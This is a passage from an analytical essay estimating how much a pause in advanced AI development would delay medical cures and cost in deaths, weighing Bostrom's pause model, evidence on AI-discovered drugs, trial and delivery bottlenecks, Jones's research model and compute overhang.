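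Bostrom also calculates how lower mortality would change the best length for a pause that begins once AGI is ready. Safety work goes fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers then have the real system to study. In one scenario, AGI is available now, and the risk of catastrophe falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The table shows the best length of pause in this scenario if mortality stays at 1/40 a year, and if it drops to 1/1400, the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch. The discount rate is how much less people value a year of life for each year they have to wait for it.

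| Initial risk from AI | Mortality stays at 1/40, 3% discount rate | Mortality drops to 1/1400, 3% discount rate | Mortality drops to 1/1400, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because safety work slows down at those points. Bostrom describes the pauses at the 3% discount rate as longer "but not dramatically so". This is because most of the safety gains come early, and because a 3% discount rate gives people a far stronger reason to hurry than a 0.07% yearly risk of death.

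Once mortality has dropped to 1/1400, AI would not lower it any further, so a longer wait adds no deaths to the gross count. People in these scenarios still want to launch AGI eventually because Bostrom assumes that it will make life better as well as longer, and that they would rather have the improvement soon. The pauses in the last two columns therefore show how long people might choose to wait if waiting caused no deaths, and can't be used to estimate how many deaths a delay causes.

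Bostrom thinks that if mortality changes dramatically around the time AGI becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than fall. AI systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or raise the risk of a major war. In the same scenario, doubling mortality to 1/20 a year shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the initial risk is 20%, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years if it is 80%.

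### How likely is a breakthrough without AI?

DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected that Bostrom's paper treats other ways of extending life as a side calculation. Bostrom models the progress of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely biotechnology is to produce a breakthrough in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. DaystarEld thought the paper therefore suited someone over 60 with cancer better than humanity as a whole, since younger people have more time to wait for other treatments.

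Barnett defended Bostrom against this sort of criticism by pointing out that the paper does cover breakthroughs without AGI, and finds that they would make longer waits worthwhile. DaystarEld replied that working out what would follow from a breakthrough is different from asking how likely one is. Both are right about what the paper contains, but neither the paper nor Barnett's defence gives that probability, and without it we can't tell how much weight to give the longer pauses in the table.

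In the same discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He added, without giving numbers, that technical progress had been slow so far and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to make much difference worldwide.

The chance that other research would match AI has to be quite high to change the death toll of a short delay much. Suppose AI would produce treatments for ageing in 2040, and there is a 10% chance that other research will have produced equally good ones by then. If it has, the delay causes no extra deaths. In the race model, the expected setback from a five-year delay therefore falls from five years to 4.5, or slightly less if we include the chance of a breakthrough between 2040 and 2045. That lowers the illustrative toll from 155 million deaths to about 140 million. To halve the toll, the chance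 of matching AI by 2040 would have to be close to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the slow progress that Bostrom and Olshansky both describe.

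## What would existing and specialised AI still contribute during a delay?

Few proposals to delay advanced AI would take away existing systems. During a five-year moratorium, biologists could keep using today's chatbots and protein-design programs, and engineers might keep improving specialised systems. Medical research would then move faster than it would without AI.

### Adding existing AI to the model

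In the accumulation model, a cure takes R years of work without AI, and advanced AI works *k* times as fast. Suppose that existing AI already lets people work *j* times as fast. By the time advanced AI arrives in year A, they have done *j*A years' worth of the work, and a delay of N years lets them do another *j*N:

cure date without the delay = A + (R − jA)/k

cure date with the delay = A + N + (R − jA − jN)/k

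setback = N − jN/k = N(1 − j/k)

If existing AI contributes nothing, *j* is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier N(1 − 1/k). If research speeds up during the delay, because more laboratories adopt AI or the specialised tools improve, *j* is the average speed over those years.

The table applies the formula to a five-year delay in two cases, one where existing AI is modest and advanced AI is very powerful, and one where the two are much closer.

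| | j = 1.3, k = 10 | j = 2, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Setback for each year of delay | 0.87 years | 0.5 years |
| Setback from a five-year delay | 4.35 years | 2.5 years |
| Extra deaths | 135 million | 78 million |
| Setback if nobody used AI during the delay | 4.5 years | 3.75 years |
| Extra deaths if nobody used AI during the delay | 140 million | 116 million |

Existing AI shortens the setback by less than two months in the first case and by 15 months in the second. The more powerful advanced AI would be, the less difference existing AI makes, because advanced AI would have done the same work very quickly.

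Existing AI matters more in a very long delay, because people using it may finish the cure before advanced AI arrives. Suppose a cure needs 60 years of unaided research, and advanced AI is due in year 10 and would make research four times as fast (*k* = 4). If existing AI doubles the speed of research (*j* = 2), people finish in year 30 without advanced AI, so a permanent ban delays the cure by ten years. If existing AI adds no speed (*j* = 1), they finish in year 60, and the ban delays the cure by 37.5 years.

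### How much time has AI saved?

The clearest evidence on *j* comes from drug development. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, took about 18 months to go from looking for a target (a molecule in the body for a drug to act on) to choosing a drug candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that the drug, rentosertib, had completed its first tests in people after 30 months. Conventional projects often take three to six years just to get from a target to the first human trial, according to the 2026 review *AI in Drug Discovery*. AI therefore saved roughly six months to three and a half years, and perhaps a little more.

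*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives 15 years as the upper end of the time it takes to develop a drug. Cutting six months from that makes development 1.03 times as fast, and cutting three and a half years makes it 1.3 times as fast. These savings are for one company's best-known drug, so the average saving may well be smaller.

Faster work before trials can raise *j* only to a limited extent. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that cancer drugs spend an average of 10.8 years in trials. If the whole process takes 15 years, AI that completed all the earlier work instantly would make it only 1.4 times as fast. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company can find a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Clinical Research News,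 *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026).

AI could also raise *j* by supplying more candidates or better ones. More candidates may not help much. Mahajan says in *AI After Drug Development* that researchers rarely lack interesting ideas, and that the problem is the enormous expense of testing each one. Amodei warned in a June 2026 essay that the systems for evaluating drugs may not be able to keep up with the flow of candidates, according to The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients*.

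Better drug candidates would help far more. Mahajan puts the failure rate of cancer drugs at 95% and would count a fall to 70% as success. That would yield six times as many working drugs from the same number of attempts. Mahajan has a stake in the idea as an employee of Noetik, a startup trying to lower the failure rate by predicting which patients will respond to a drug.

### Have the drugs worked?

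As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. Takeda (2026) tested it in two Phase 3 trials, the large trials that companies run before applying for approval. The trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 patients in 21 countries and randomly assigned them to zasocitinib, a placebo or an existing pill called apremilast. After 16 weeks, these shares of patients had clear or almost clear skin:

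| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | 71.4% | 69.2% |
| Apremilast | 32.1% | 29.7% |
| Placebo | 10.7% | 12.6% |

Zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, a newer pill that acts on the same protein, in a direct comparison. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA should decide on approval in mid-March 2027.

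These results are strong, but they are weak evidence of how many deaths AI can prevent. Psoriasis rarely kills people, and the protein was already a known target. Nimbus used machine learning and physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its head of research told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so even approval on schedule would come about seven years later.

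Rentosertib is a better test, because AI both found its target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal scarring of the lungs. In a Phase 2a trial, an early test of whether a drug works, 71 patients in China took one of several doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. AJMC reports that the amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on the placebo (a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6). The result is promising, but the intervals overlap and the trial was short.

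Insilico has begun a Phase 3 trial that will follow about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year. The first patient took the drug in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Generate Biomedicines plans to enrol 786 people in each of two Phase 3 trials of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that it improved with AI, and expects results between late 2028 and early 2029. A delay in advanced AI need not affect any of these dates.

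Other drugs have done worse. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but Bilodeau reports that the treatment got no further than an early trial. Recursion Pharmaceuticals found that its drug REC-994 had only limited effects. The drug DSP-1181 appeared safe in its first trial but went no further, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

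AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded (87.5%), compared with 40–65% for drugs in the past. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, roughly the usual rate. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests this is because AI is good at designing molecules with good drug-like properties, but doesn't yet make it more likely that acting on the chosen target will help patients.

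Chance alone probably doesn't explain the Phase 1 result, because even with only 24 drugs, the 95% confidence interval (about 69% to 96%) is above the historical range. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a more serious objection from Bender and colleagues: most AI companies work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves.

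If AI raised Phase 1 success from about 52% to 87.5% and changed nothing else, the share of drugs entering trials that reach patients would rise by about two-thirds. This gain is unproven, but it could raise *j* above the limit of 1.4, which is based only on the time saved on each drug.

### Would exempting biology tools save most of the cures?

Some supporters of a slowdown want to hold back general-purpose models while letting specialised biology tools advance. They point out that much of AI's contribution to science has come from programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, whereas they worry most about large language models. If specialised tools can find the cures, a targeted pause would delay few of them.

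Specialised AI tools have made some laboratory work much easier. Researchers designing a protein to stick to a chosen target used to generate hundreds of thousands of random candidates, then pick out the most promising with AlphaFold. Mahajan says a program called BindCraft has greatly reduced this work, and considers it transformative for well-studied targets. AI might also find new uses for old drugs. Dattani and Trefethen, who present the medical podcast *Hard Drugs*, are hopeful about this, partly because manufacturers already know how to make many such drugs cheaply.

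Specialised AI might improve trials too. Unlearn.AI uses data from past trials to simulate a comparison group, so that a new trial needs fewer patients. Other companies look in patients' data for early signs that a treatment is working, which could shorten Alzheimer's trials that now take many years. Artera AI has already won FDA approval for a tool that predicts which prostate cancer patients will benefit from a hormone-blocking treatment. But Mahajan says it is "not obviously true" that AI for clinical trials has produced benefits overall yet. Such AI needs data from human patients, which is the hardest kind to collect, and earlier trials often threw away the samples that would have provided it.

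Under the formula, an exemption that raises *j* from *j*₁ to *j*₂ during the delay shortens the setback by N(*j*₂ − *j*₁)/*k*. Suppose *k* is 10 and exempting biology tools raises *j* from 1.3 to 2. In a five-year delay, the exemption would bring cures forward by about four months and prevent 11 million deaths. That would be well worth having, but the delay would still set medicine back by four years and cause 124 million deaths.

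A targeted pause would delay cures only slightly if specialised AI were nearly as useful to medicine as advanced AI. Reducing the setback to a tenth of the delay would require *j* to be 90% of *k*. The success rates so far suggest that specialised AI is nowhere near this, unless advanced AI would also be a disappointment. People have been too optimistic about protein design before. Dattani quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who recalls papers from the early 2000s that gave the impression that researchers had solved problems they are still working on today.

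The best answer for supporters of an exemption is that advanced AI would face many of the same obstacles. If *k* were only 3 because patients still had to spend years in trials, and specialised AI raised *j* to 2, a five-year delay would set cures back by 20 months. An exemption would then preserve most of what advanced AI could offer.

### Is the economy too small?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* that better medical research isn't enough, because the world economy is too small to supply what future treatments will need. For instance, extending human life beyond 120 years might take machines that repair cells molecule by molecule, and these would need materials and factories that don't yet exist. They expect general-purpose AI to build these by doing almost every kind of work.

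Their main examples are historical. Besides liquid helium, an MRI scanner needs sensitive radio electronics, which were poorly developed until the 1940s, and affordable computers fast enough to turn the signals into images, which arrived only in the 1970s. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it had little practical use until wartime investment made large-scale production possible in the 1940s. Engineers produced it using methods originally developed for making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber. Similarly, refrigeration began in the food industry and later kept vaccines cold on their way to patients.

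All three authors work at Mechanize, which builds training environments to help AI automate software engineering, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there. They would benefit if readers concluded that medicine needs general-purpose AI. They are open about this aim, and their historical examples don't depend on it, but their forecast of AI's economic effects deserves more caution.

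We can put their argument into the accumulation model by treating economic growth as the work that remains. Suppose, for illustration, that a treatment needs an economy ten times the size of today's. At 3% growth a year, this would take 78 years. If advanced AI raised growth to 30%, it would take just under nine years, so *k* is about 9. A five-year delay then sets the treatment back by 4.4 years. If existing AI raised growth to 4%, the setback would be only about two months shorter, and an exemption for biology tools would hardly change the setback.

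This argument applies only to treatments that need new industries. Zasocitinib and rentosertib are both pills, and neither needs a new industry. New drugs that fail in Phase 2 often do so because they don't help patients, and a larger economy wouldn't make them work. Barnett and colleagues could reply that such drugs fail because today's tools are too crude for diseases such as Alzheimer's. That may be true of ageing, but halving the number of deaths, as in the illustrative numbers, is much less ambitious than extending lives past 120.

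Penicillin production grew because governments at war wanted it to, which also suggests that a determined effort can sometimes build the missing industry without waiting for the whole economy to transform.

Both sides may be right about different diseases. Suppose better drugs alone could prevent half of the avertable deaths, with *j* at 2 and *k* at 4, and preventing the other half requires the larger economy. A five-year delay then sets the drugs back by 2.5 years and the other treatments by 4.4. The average setback is about 3.5 years, or 107 million deaths.

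### What evidence would settle the matter?

Nobody seems to have measured *j* for medical research as a whole. The time saved before trials is the easiest part to observe, but it is the least useful for estimating how many patients will live longer.

Phase 2 success rates would be more informative if researchers compared AI-discovered drugs with conventional ones for similar diseases and equally well-understood targets. They would need about 50 completed Phase 2 programmes to distinguish a true success rate of 60% from the usual 40% with reasonable confidence. AI companies had put 75 drugs into trials by 2023, so enough results could accumulate within several years. A rate that stayed near 40% would suggest that AI mainly saves time at the start, and that *j* is still at most slightly above 1.4. A much higher rate, especially for new targets, would strengthen the case for an exemption.

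Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will test a target that AI chose, but one success or failure can't establish a rate. Researchers would also have to weight new treatments by the deaths they prevent. Otherwise, a drug company could estimate a high *j* from ten new psoriasis pills that barely change how many people die.

Researchers could test Barnett and colleagues' claim about the economy by recording why promising treatments stall. If the treatments usually fail in patients, better knowledge of biology matters most. If they work but nobody can make the materials or build the equipment, the claim is stronger.

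Knowing *j* precisely would still leave *k* uncertain, because no one can observe how much advanced AI speeds up medical research until that AI exists. If *j* is 1.3, a five-year delay sets cures back by 1.75 years when *k* is 2, and by 4.35 years when *k* is 10.

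## Can trials, factories and delivery absorb part of the delay?

Even if AI finds a drug quickly, testing it, making it and getting it to patients takes years. These steps can absorb part of a delay in AI only if they go ahead during the delay. If a trial can't begin until AI has designed the drug, a delay in AI delays the trial too.

### Waiting after AI and waiting alongside it

A two-year delay in AI means that patients get an AI-designed drug two years later, whether its trials take eight weeks or eight years. The delay still causes N(a − b) extra deaths.

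A step whose timing doesn't depend on AI can absorb some of the delay, as the vaccine factory opening in 2037 did. Suppose AI would have drug candidates ready in 2030, but hospitals won't have the trial sites and staff to test them until 2033. Without a delay, the candidates wait three years. The trials still start in 2033 if AI is delayed by two years, but a five-year delay moves them to 2035, two years later than they otherwise would have started.

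The three years of waiting are slack, the time by which one step can slip without moving the finishing date. With S years of slack,

setback = N − S, or zero if N is less than S

If every cure had three years of slack, a five-year delay would cause 62 million deaths on the illustrative numbers instead of 155 million.

A step creates slack only if a delay in AI would not change the step's dates and the step would finish after AI's part of the work. Project planners call the sequence of steps that sets the finishing date the critical path. In the example, trial capacity is on the critical path if AI is up to three years late, and AI is on it if the delay is longer.

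| Step | Can it go ahead before the AI arrives? | Can it absorb a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of a drug that AI designs | No | No |
| A factory specially for that drug | No | No |
| Long studies of how people age | Yes | Yes, if the AI would have had to wait for the results |
| Agreement on quicker ways to measure a drug's effect | Yes | Yes, if trials would have had to wait for it |
| Clinics, cold storage and trained staff | Yes | Yes, in places that don't yet have them |
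| Reforms that regulators make only when AI drugs pile up | No | No |

The wait for medical data may be the best example of something that could absorb part of the delay. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that much of the cancer data scientists need doesn't exist yet, and that they can collect it only "at the pace of natural aging". If no one can design a certain treatment until a study of older volunteers ends in 2040, then it doesn't matter for that treatment whether AI arrives in 2032 or 2037. But if only AI would have thought of the study, a delay in AI delays the study too.

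Agreeing on what a trial should measure can also take a long time. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* describes a 12-year effort to have regulators accept bone density as a measure of whether osteoporosis drugs work, so that trials don't have to wait for patients to break bones. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque approval process. People can work on all of these problems before advanced AI arrives.

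### A queue is different from slack

Amodei worries, as he also said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, that AI's drugs will overwhelm the approval system. Even if those drugs have to queue, a delay in AI could still do harm, because AI would improve the quality of the drugs in trials. The trial system will be busy with or without AI, since researchers already have more ideas than they can afford to test, as Mahajan says.

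Suppose the world can put 100 drugs a year through trials. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed today, according to Teslo, so these trials would yield ten new drugs a year. If 30% of the candidates found by AI succeeded, the same trials would yield 30. A five-year delay would then leave the world 100 drugs behind, and trials of AI's candidates would take three years and four months to make up the difference. The accumulation model gives the same setback when *k* is 3. If AI found more candidates but no better ones, the trials would still yield ten new drugs a year, and the delay would cause no setback.

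### Jones's model of bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Jones (2025) gives a way to estimate how much bottlenecks would slow AI's research. The model treats research as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In the model, how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the slow tasks hold back the rest.

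The parameter θ measures the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ were 1, research output would be the ordinary average of the tasks' outputs, and high output on one task could make up for failure at another. Jones considers values below zero, at which the weakest tasks matter most. At θ = −1, research output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, research output is 1, and it rises only to 2 if one task becomes infinitely productive.

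For θ = −1, Jones's formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / [ (s/√λ) × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s) ]²

Here *s* is the share of research spending that goes on things other than labour, such as machines, γ is the share of tasks that machines already do, λ is how many times more productive the machines become, and ρ is the share of their present tasks that people keep. Jones takes *s* to be a third, in line with official spending figures, and γ to be a half.

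For example, if AI takes over half of people's tasks (ρ = 0.5) and machines become ten times as productive (λ = 10), the machine tasks contribute 0.158 to the sum in the square brackets and the human tasks contribute 0.333. The total is 0.491, so research becomes 1/0.491² = 4.1 times as fast. If the machines were infinitely productive, their tasks would add nothing to the sum and research would be nine times as fast. That is only about twice the speed reached with λ = 10, because people still do half their old tasks at their old pace.

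In the model, if the machines became infinitely productive but took over no new tasks, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. The machine tasks account for a third of what holds research back, so removing that limit makes research 1.5 times as fast. It also frees a third of the budget, which pays for 1.5 times as much human work. The combined effect is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

These speed-ups are relative to today's research, whereas *k* is relative to research without AI. Suppose existing AI speeds up research by a factor of *j*, and advanced AI multiplies that by *m*. Then *k* = *jm* and the setback is N(1 − 1/m), so we don't need to know *j*, as long as existing AI gets no better during the delay. The table shows the setback when advanced AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it does.

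| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up | Setback from a five-year delay | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 2.8 years | 86 million |
| 25% | 4 | 3.75 years | 116 million |
| 50% | 9 | 4.4 years | 138 million |
| 90% | 225 | 4.98 years | 154 million |

AI that can do most of the research work of human experts belongs in the lower half of the table, unless much of that work turns out to need doing by hand in a laboratory. In that half, even severe bottlenecks absorb little of the delay. With half the tasks automated and machines only ten times as productive, the setback is still 3.8 years.

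The value of θ is uncertain. In earlier work, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1, but they compared teams of people, and machines may combine differently. The value of θ affects the speed-up much more than it affects how far a delay sets cures back. With half of people's tasks automated by perfect machines, the largest speed-up is about 5 times if θ is −2, and a five-year delay sets cures back by 4.0 years. If θ is −0.5, the largest speed-up is about 27 times and the same delay sets cures back by 4.8 years.

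Jones assumes that laboratories can spend what they save on AI's tasks to get more out of the others. This is less plausible when the slow task is a trial, because extra money can pay for more trial sites but can't make a disease develop sooner. If the savings bought nothing, the 2.25 in the first row would fall to 1.5, and the setback to 1.7 years. Jones expects progress to speed up only modestly in fields that depend heavily on experiments, such as drug development.

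### When the length of trials does matter

Jones's model describes the pace of research and doesn't include a fixed wait afterward, such as the time a trial takes. If many trials run at once, their length delays each cure but needn't slow the rate at which new cures reach patients.

Trial length does affect the setback if researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug. Suppose a cure takes three rounds, each with two years of design and four years of trials. If AI made design instantaneous, a round would take four years instead of six. During a six-year delay, people would complete one round, which would have taken four years with AI, so the setback would be two years. If trials took only one year per round, people would complete two rounds during the delay. Those rounds would have taken two years with AI, so the setback would be four years. The same delay does more harm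 when trials are short because design takes up a larger share of the total time, and AI could have saved that time.

Teslo gives a reason to expect many such rounds. Researchers train most AI for drug development on data from animals and from cells in dishes, which imperfectly predict how drugs work in people. Improving the AI requires data from human trials, which arrive only as fast as the trials run. Small early trials are particularly useful because they show how a drug behaves in the body and finish fairly quickly.

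### How short could trials become?

A new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The article concludes that no one could cure humanity's ills within a decade. This is slightly overstated, because a seven-year trial would fit, but it would leave only three years to discover the drug and no time for a second attempt if the drug failed, as nine in ten do.

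The article disputes Amodei's prediction. In a November 2026 video for investors, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible. Amodei was selling shares at the time, but he had made much the same argument two years earlier.

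In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so companies need huge trials to show that it works. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because they plainly worked, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects that the best drugs AI develops could go through the whole process in about a year, with many drugs in trials at once and "a few tries" at each problem.

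Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are separate things. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on a strain of evidence that is unusually reliable, rats without ovaries, and 83.7% of large final trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet those trials still follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. (Teslo also attributes to Amodei a prediction that trials will take one year. In the transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast, it is the host, Dwarkesh Patel, who supposes this, while Amodei says only that trials will be much faster "but not infinitely fast".)

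Osteoporosis shows that reliable drugs don't always get quick trials, but Amodei's argument is about drugs with very large effects. Suppose 3% of patients in the comparison group would break a bone during a trial. By the usual formula, researchers need about 9,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that prevents 30% of fractures, but only about 700 for a drug that prevents 90%. If the more effective drug worked at once, they could instead follow 9,600 patients for a few months rather than several years.

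But small trials can miss dangerous side effects. In a trial of 700 people, about 350 would take the drug, and a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand would have a 70% chance of not appearing at all. In Trefethen and Dattani's *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, Trefethen thinks AI will have more trouble shortening safety testing than tests of whether drugs work. He is more hopeful about treatments for people already very ill, who may accept greater risks, than about preventive drugs for healthy people. The difficulty would particularly affect drugs against ageing, which healthy people might take for decades.

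The dispute over how long trials take matters a great deal to anyone waiting for a cure, but much less to the death toll of a delay. When trials follow the AI's work, a delay in AI pushes the cure back by the same amount whether the trials take one year or eight.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei accepts that bottlenecks would limit even very capable AI. Cells and animals take time to grow, data are often poor or missing, and laws restrict what researchers may do to people. But he thinks AI would find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or measures of ageing that show within months whether a drug works.

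Amodei estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of progress in biology. A small number of scientists make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent is scarcer than equipment. Many of these discoveries could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others.

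Amodei's figure of fifty years of progress in five years means that *k* is about 10. Bottlenecks are the reason *k* isn't 100 or 1,000, but at *k* = 10 they absorb only six months of a five-year delay.

The estimate is a guess, as Amodei says, but it is compatible with Jones's model. Any disagreement between Amodei and Jones would be about how much of biology AI can take over. Amodei imagines AI that does nearly everything biologists do, including directing people and robots in the laboratory. If AI took over 90% of people's tasks and machines became ten times as productive, Jones's formula would give a speed-up of 14. If AI took over fewer than half of those tasks, research could not become ten times as fast at θ = −1, however intelligent the AI was.

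### Getting cures to everyone

Delivery can take longer than trials. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei compared the COVID vaccines, which took about a year and a half to roll out, with the polio vaccine, which has existed for more than fifty years and still hasn't eliminated the disease. But delivery can be quick when a government makes it a priority. Trefethen and Dattani describe how Egypt, where probably more than 10% of people had hepatitis C, cut the rate to near zero within a few years by screening people and treating those infected.

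Amodei guesses that perhaps half the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. This may be optimistic, since world health is about 48 years behind that of rich countries by Clancy's comparisons. But slow delivery absorbs a delay in AI only if the obstacles to delivery would shrink during the delay anyway. If the polio vaccine had come five years later, vaccination campaigns would have started five years later too, though better roads and telephones might have helped them catch up somewhat.

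New clinics and refrigerated storage, by contrast, will serve many treatments, and countries will keep building them whether or not AI is late. Suppose a third of avertable deaths occur in places that couldn't deliver the new cures until at least five years after they became available elsewhere, and that a lack of clinics was the only obstacle. A five-year delay would then cause no extra deaths in those places, and the total attributed to the delay would fall from 155 million to 103 million. The one-third share is invented, and measuring it would require finding out what would hold up delivery in each country.

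Trefethen and Dattani name other obstacles that more intelligence might not remove. Treatments that need an expert in the room will stay expensive, and some people won't trust them. Companies have little reason to develop new antibiotics, which doctors would use sparingly, or drugs for diseases of poor countries. If no one would pay to test or deliver a cure, with or without the delay, the people it could have saved die either way, and their deaths don't belong in the avertable share.

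### If AI clears the bottleneck

Slack depends on the other step keeping to its own timetable. Suppose the AI that produces candidates in 2030 arrives in 2029 and can also organise trial sites, recruit patients and handle paperwork, so that there is enough trial capacity two years after it arrives. Without AI, the capacity would still be ready in 2033.

| | AI doesn't affect trial capacity | AI provides trial capacity in two years |
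|---|---|---|
| Trials begin, no delay | 2033 | 2031 |
| Trials begin, two-year delay | 2033 | 2033 |
| Trials begin, five-year delay | 2035 | 2035 |
| Setback from a two-year delay | None | 2 years |
| Setback from a five-year delay | 2 years | 4 years |

With a delay, the trials begin on the same dates in both columns. The setback is larger in the second column because patients would have had the drugs sooner if AI had come on time. Anyone who argues that a delay would be harmless because the trial system is crowded today therefore assumes that AI would have left it crowded.

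AI already helps with some of this work. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors that it can cut the time to write trial reports "from months to minutes", and Teslo says AI can help choose sites and match patients to trials. But Teslo expects only marginal gains without deep regulatory reform, and Amodei also wants regulators to change their procedures. A delay in AI would postpone those changes if regulators made them only in response to many promising drugs. If regulators made them anyway, the changes would be ready when the AI arrived.

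Such a reform might resemble Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and researchers only notify the national regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States. Suppose reforms like this brought the 2033 trial capacity forward to 2031, without any help from AI. Trials of the AI's drugs would then begin in 2031 instead of 2033, or in 2032 if AI came two years late. Patients would get the drugs sooner in either case, but the two-year delay in AI, which made no difference before the reforms, would now make them wait a year longer.

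## Can lost time be made up once a delay ends?

Suppose governments pause the development of more capable AI for three years. If developers then resume exactly where they stopped, advanced AI arrives three years late. But chips, software and biological data may improve during the pause, and developers might make up some of the lost progress if they can use these improvements immediately. The delay in advanced AI may therefore be shorter than the pause. It may also be longer, if the pause breaks up research teams or governments don't lift it on time.

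### What builds up during a pause

People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang, and usually mention it as a warning. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, because AI might advance explosively once the pause ended, without giving people a chance to learn from living with weaker systems. But an overhang also lowers the gross count of deaths from a delay, because it brings cures closer to their original dates.

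Two figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, give a rough idea of its size. According to *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks*, better software reduces the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability by a factor of about six each year. *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Together, better software and more chips have the same effect as multiplying computing power by 6 × 2.6 = 15.6 each year.

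Now suppose a three-year pause stops all work on algorithms (the methods for training and running AI), while companies keep installing chips at the same rate. When the pause ends, they have 2.6³ = 17.6 times as much computing power as when it began, about the same gain as chips and algorithms together would have produced in one year. The added chips therefore make up about one of the three years, and advanced AI arrives about two years late.

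On these figures, chips account for about a third of AI progress and algorithms for two-thirds. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80% for algorithms, and attributes the rest to training on more computing power and better data. With those shares, seven to 14 months of a three-year pause on algorithms would be made up. This assumes that companies would keep buying chips even though they couldn't train better models on them. They might, because they also need chips to run their existing models, but investors could lose interest.

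Biological data and laboratory robots can build up in the same way during a delay. Like the human research that continues in that time, they leave AI with less to do when it arrives.

### How many deaths recovery prevents

How much the recovery helps depends on when it happens. Suppose the pause ends just as the first cures would have started reaching patients. One year has been recovered, so medicine is two years behind schedule. From then on, it follows AI's progress exactly. The table shows the extra deaths if medicine never recovers those two years, recovers them evenly over a decade, or recovers them at once.

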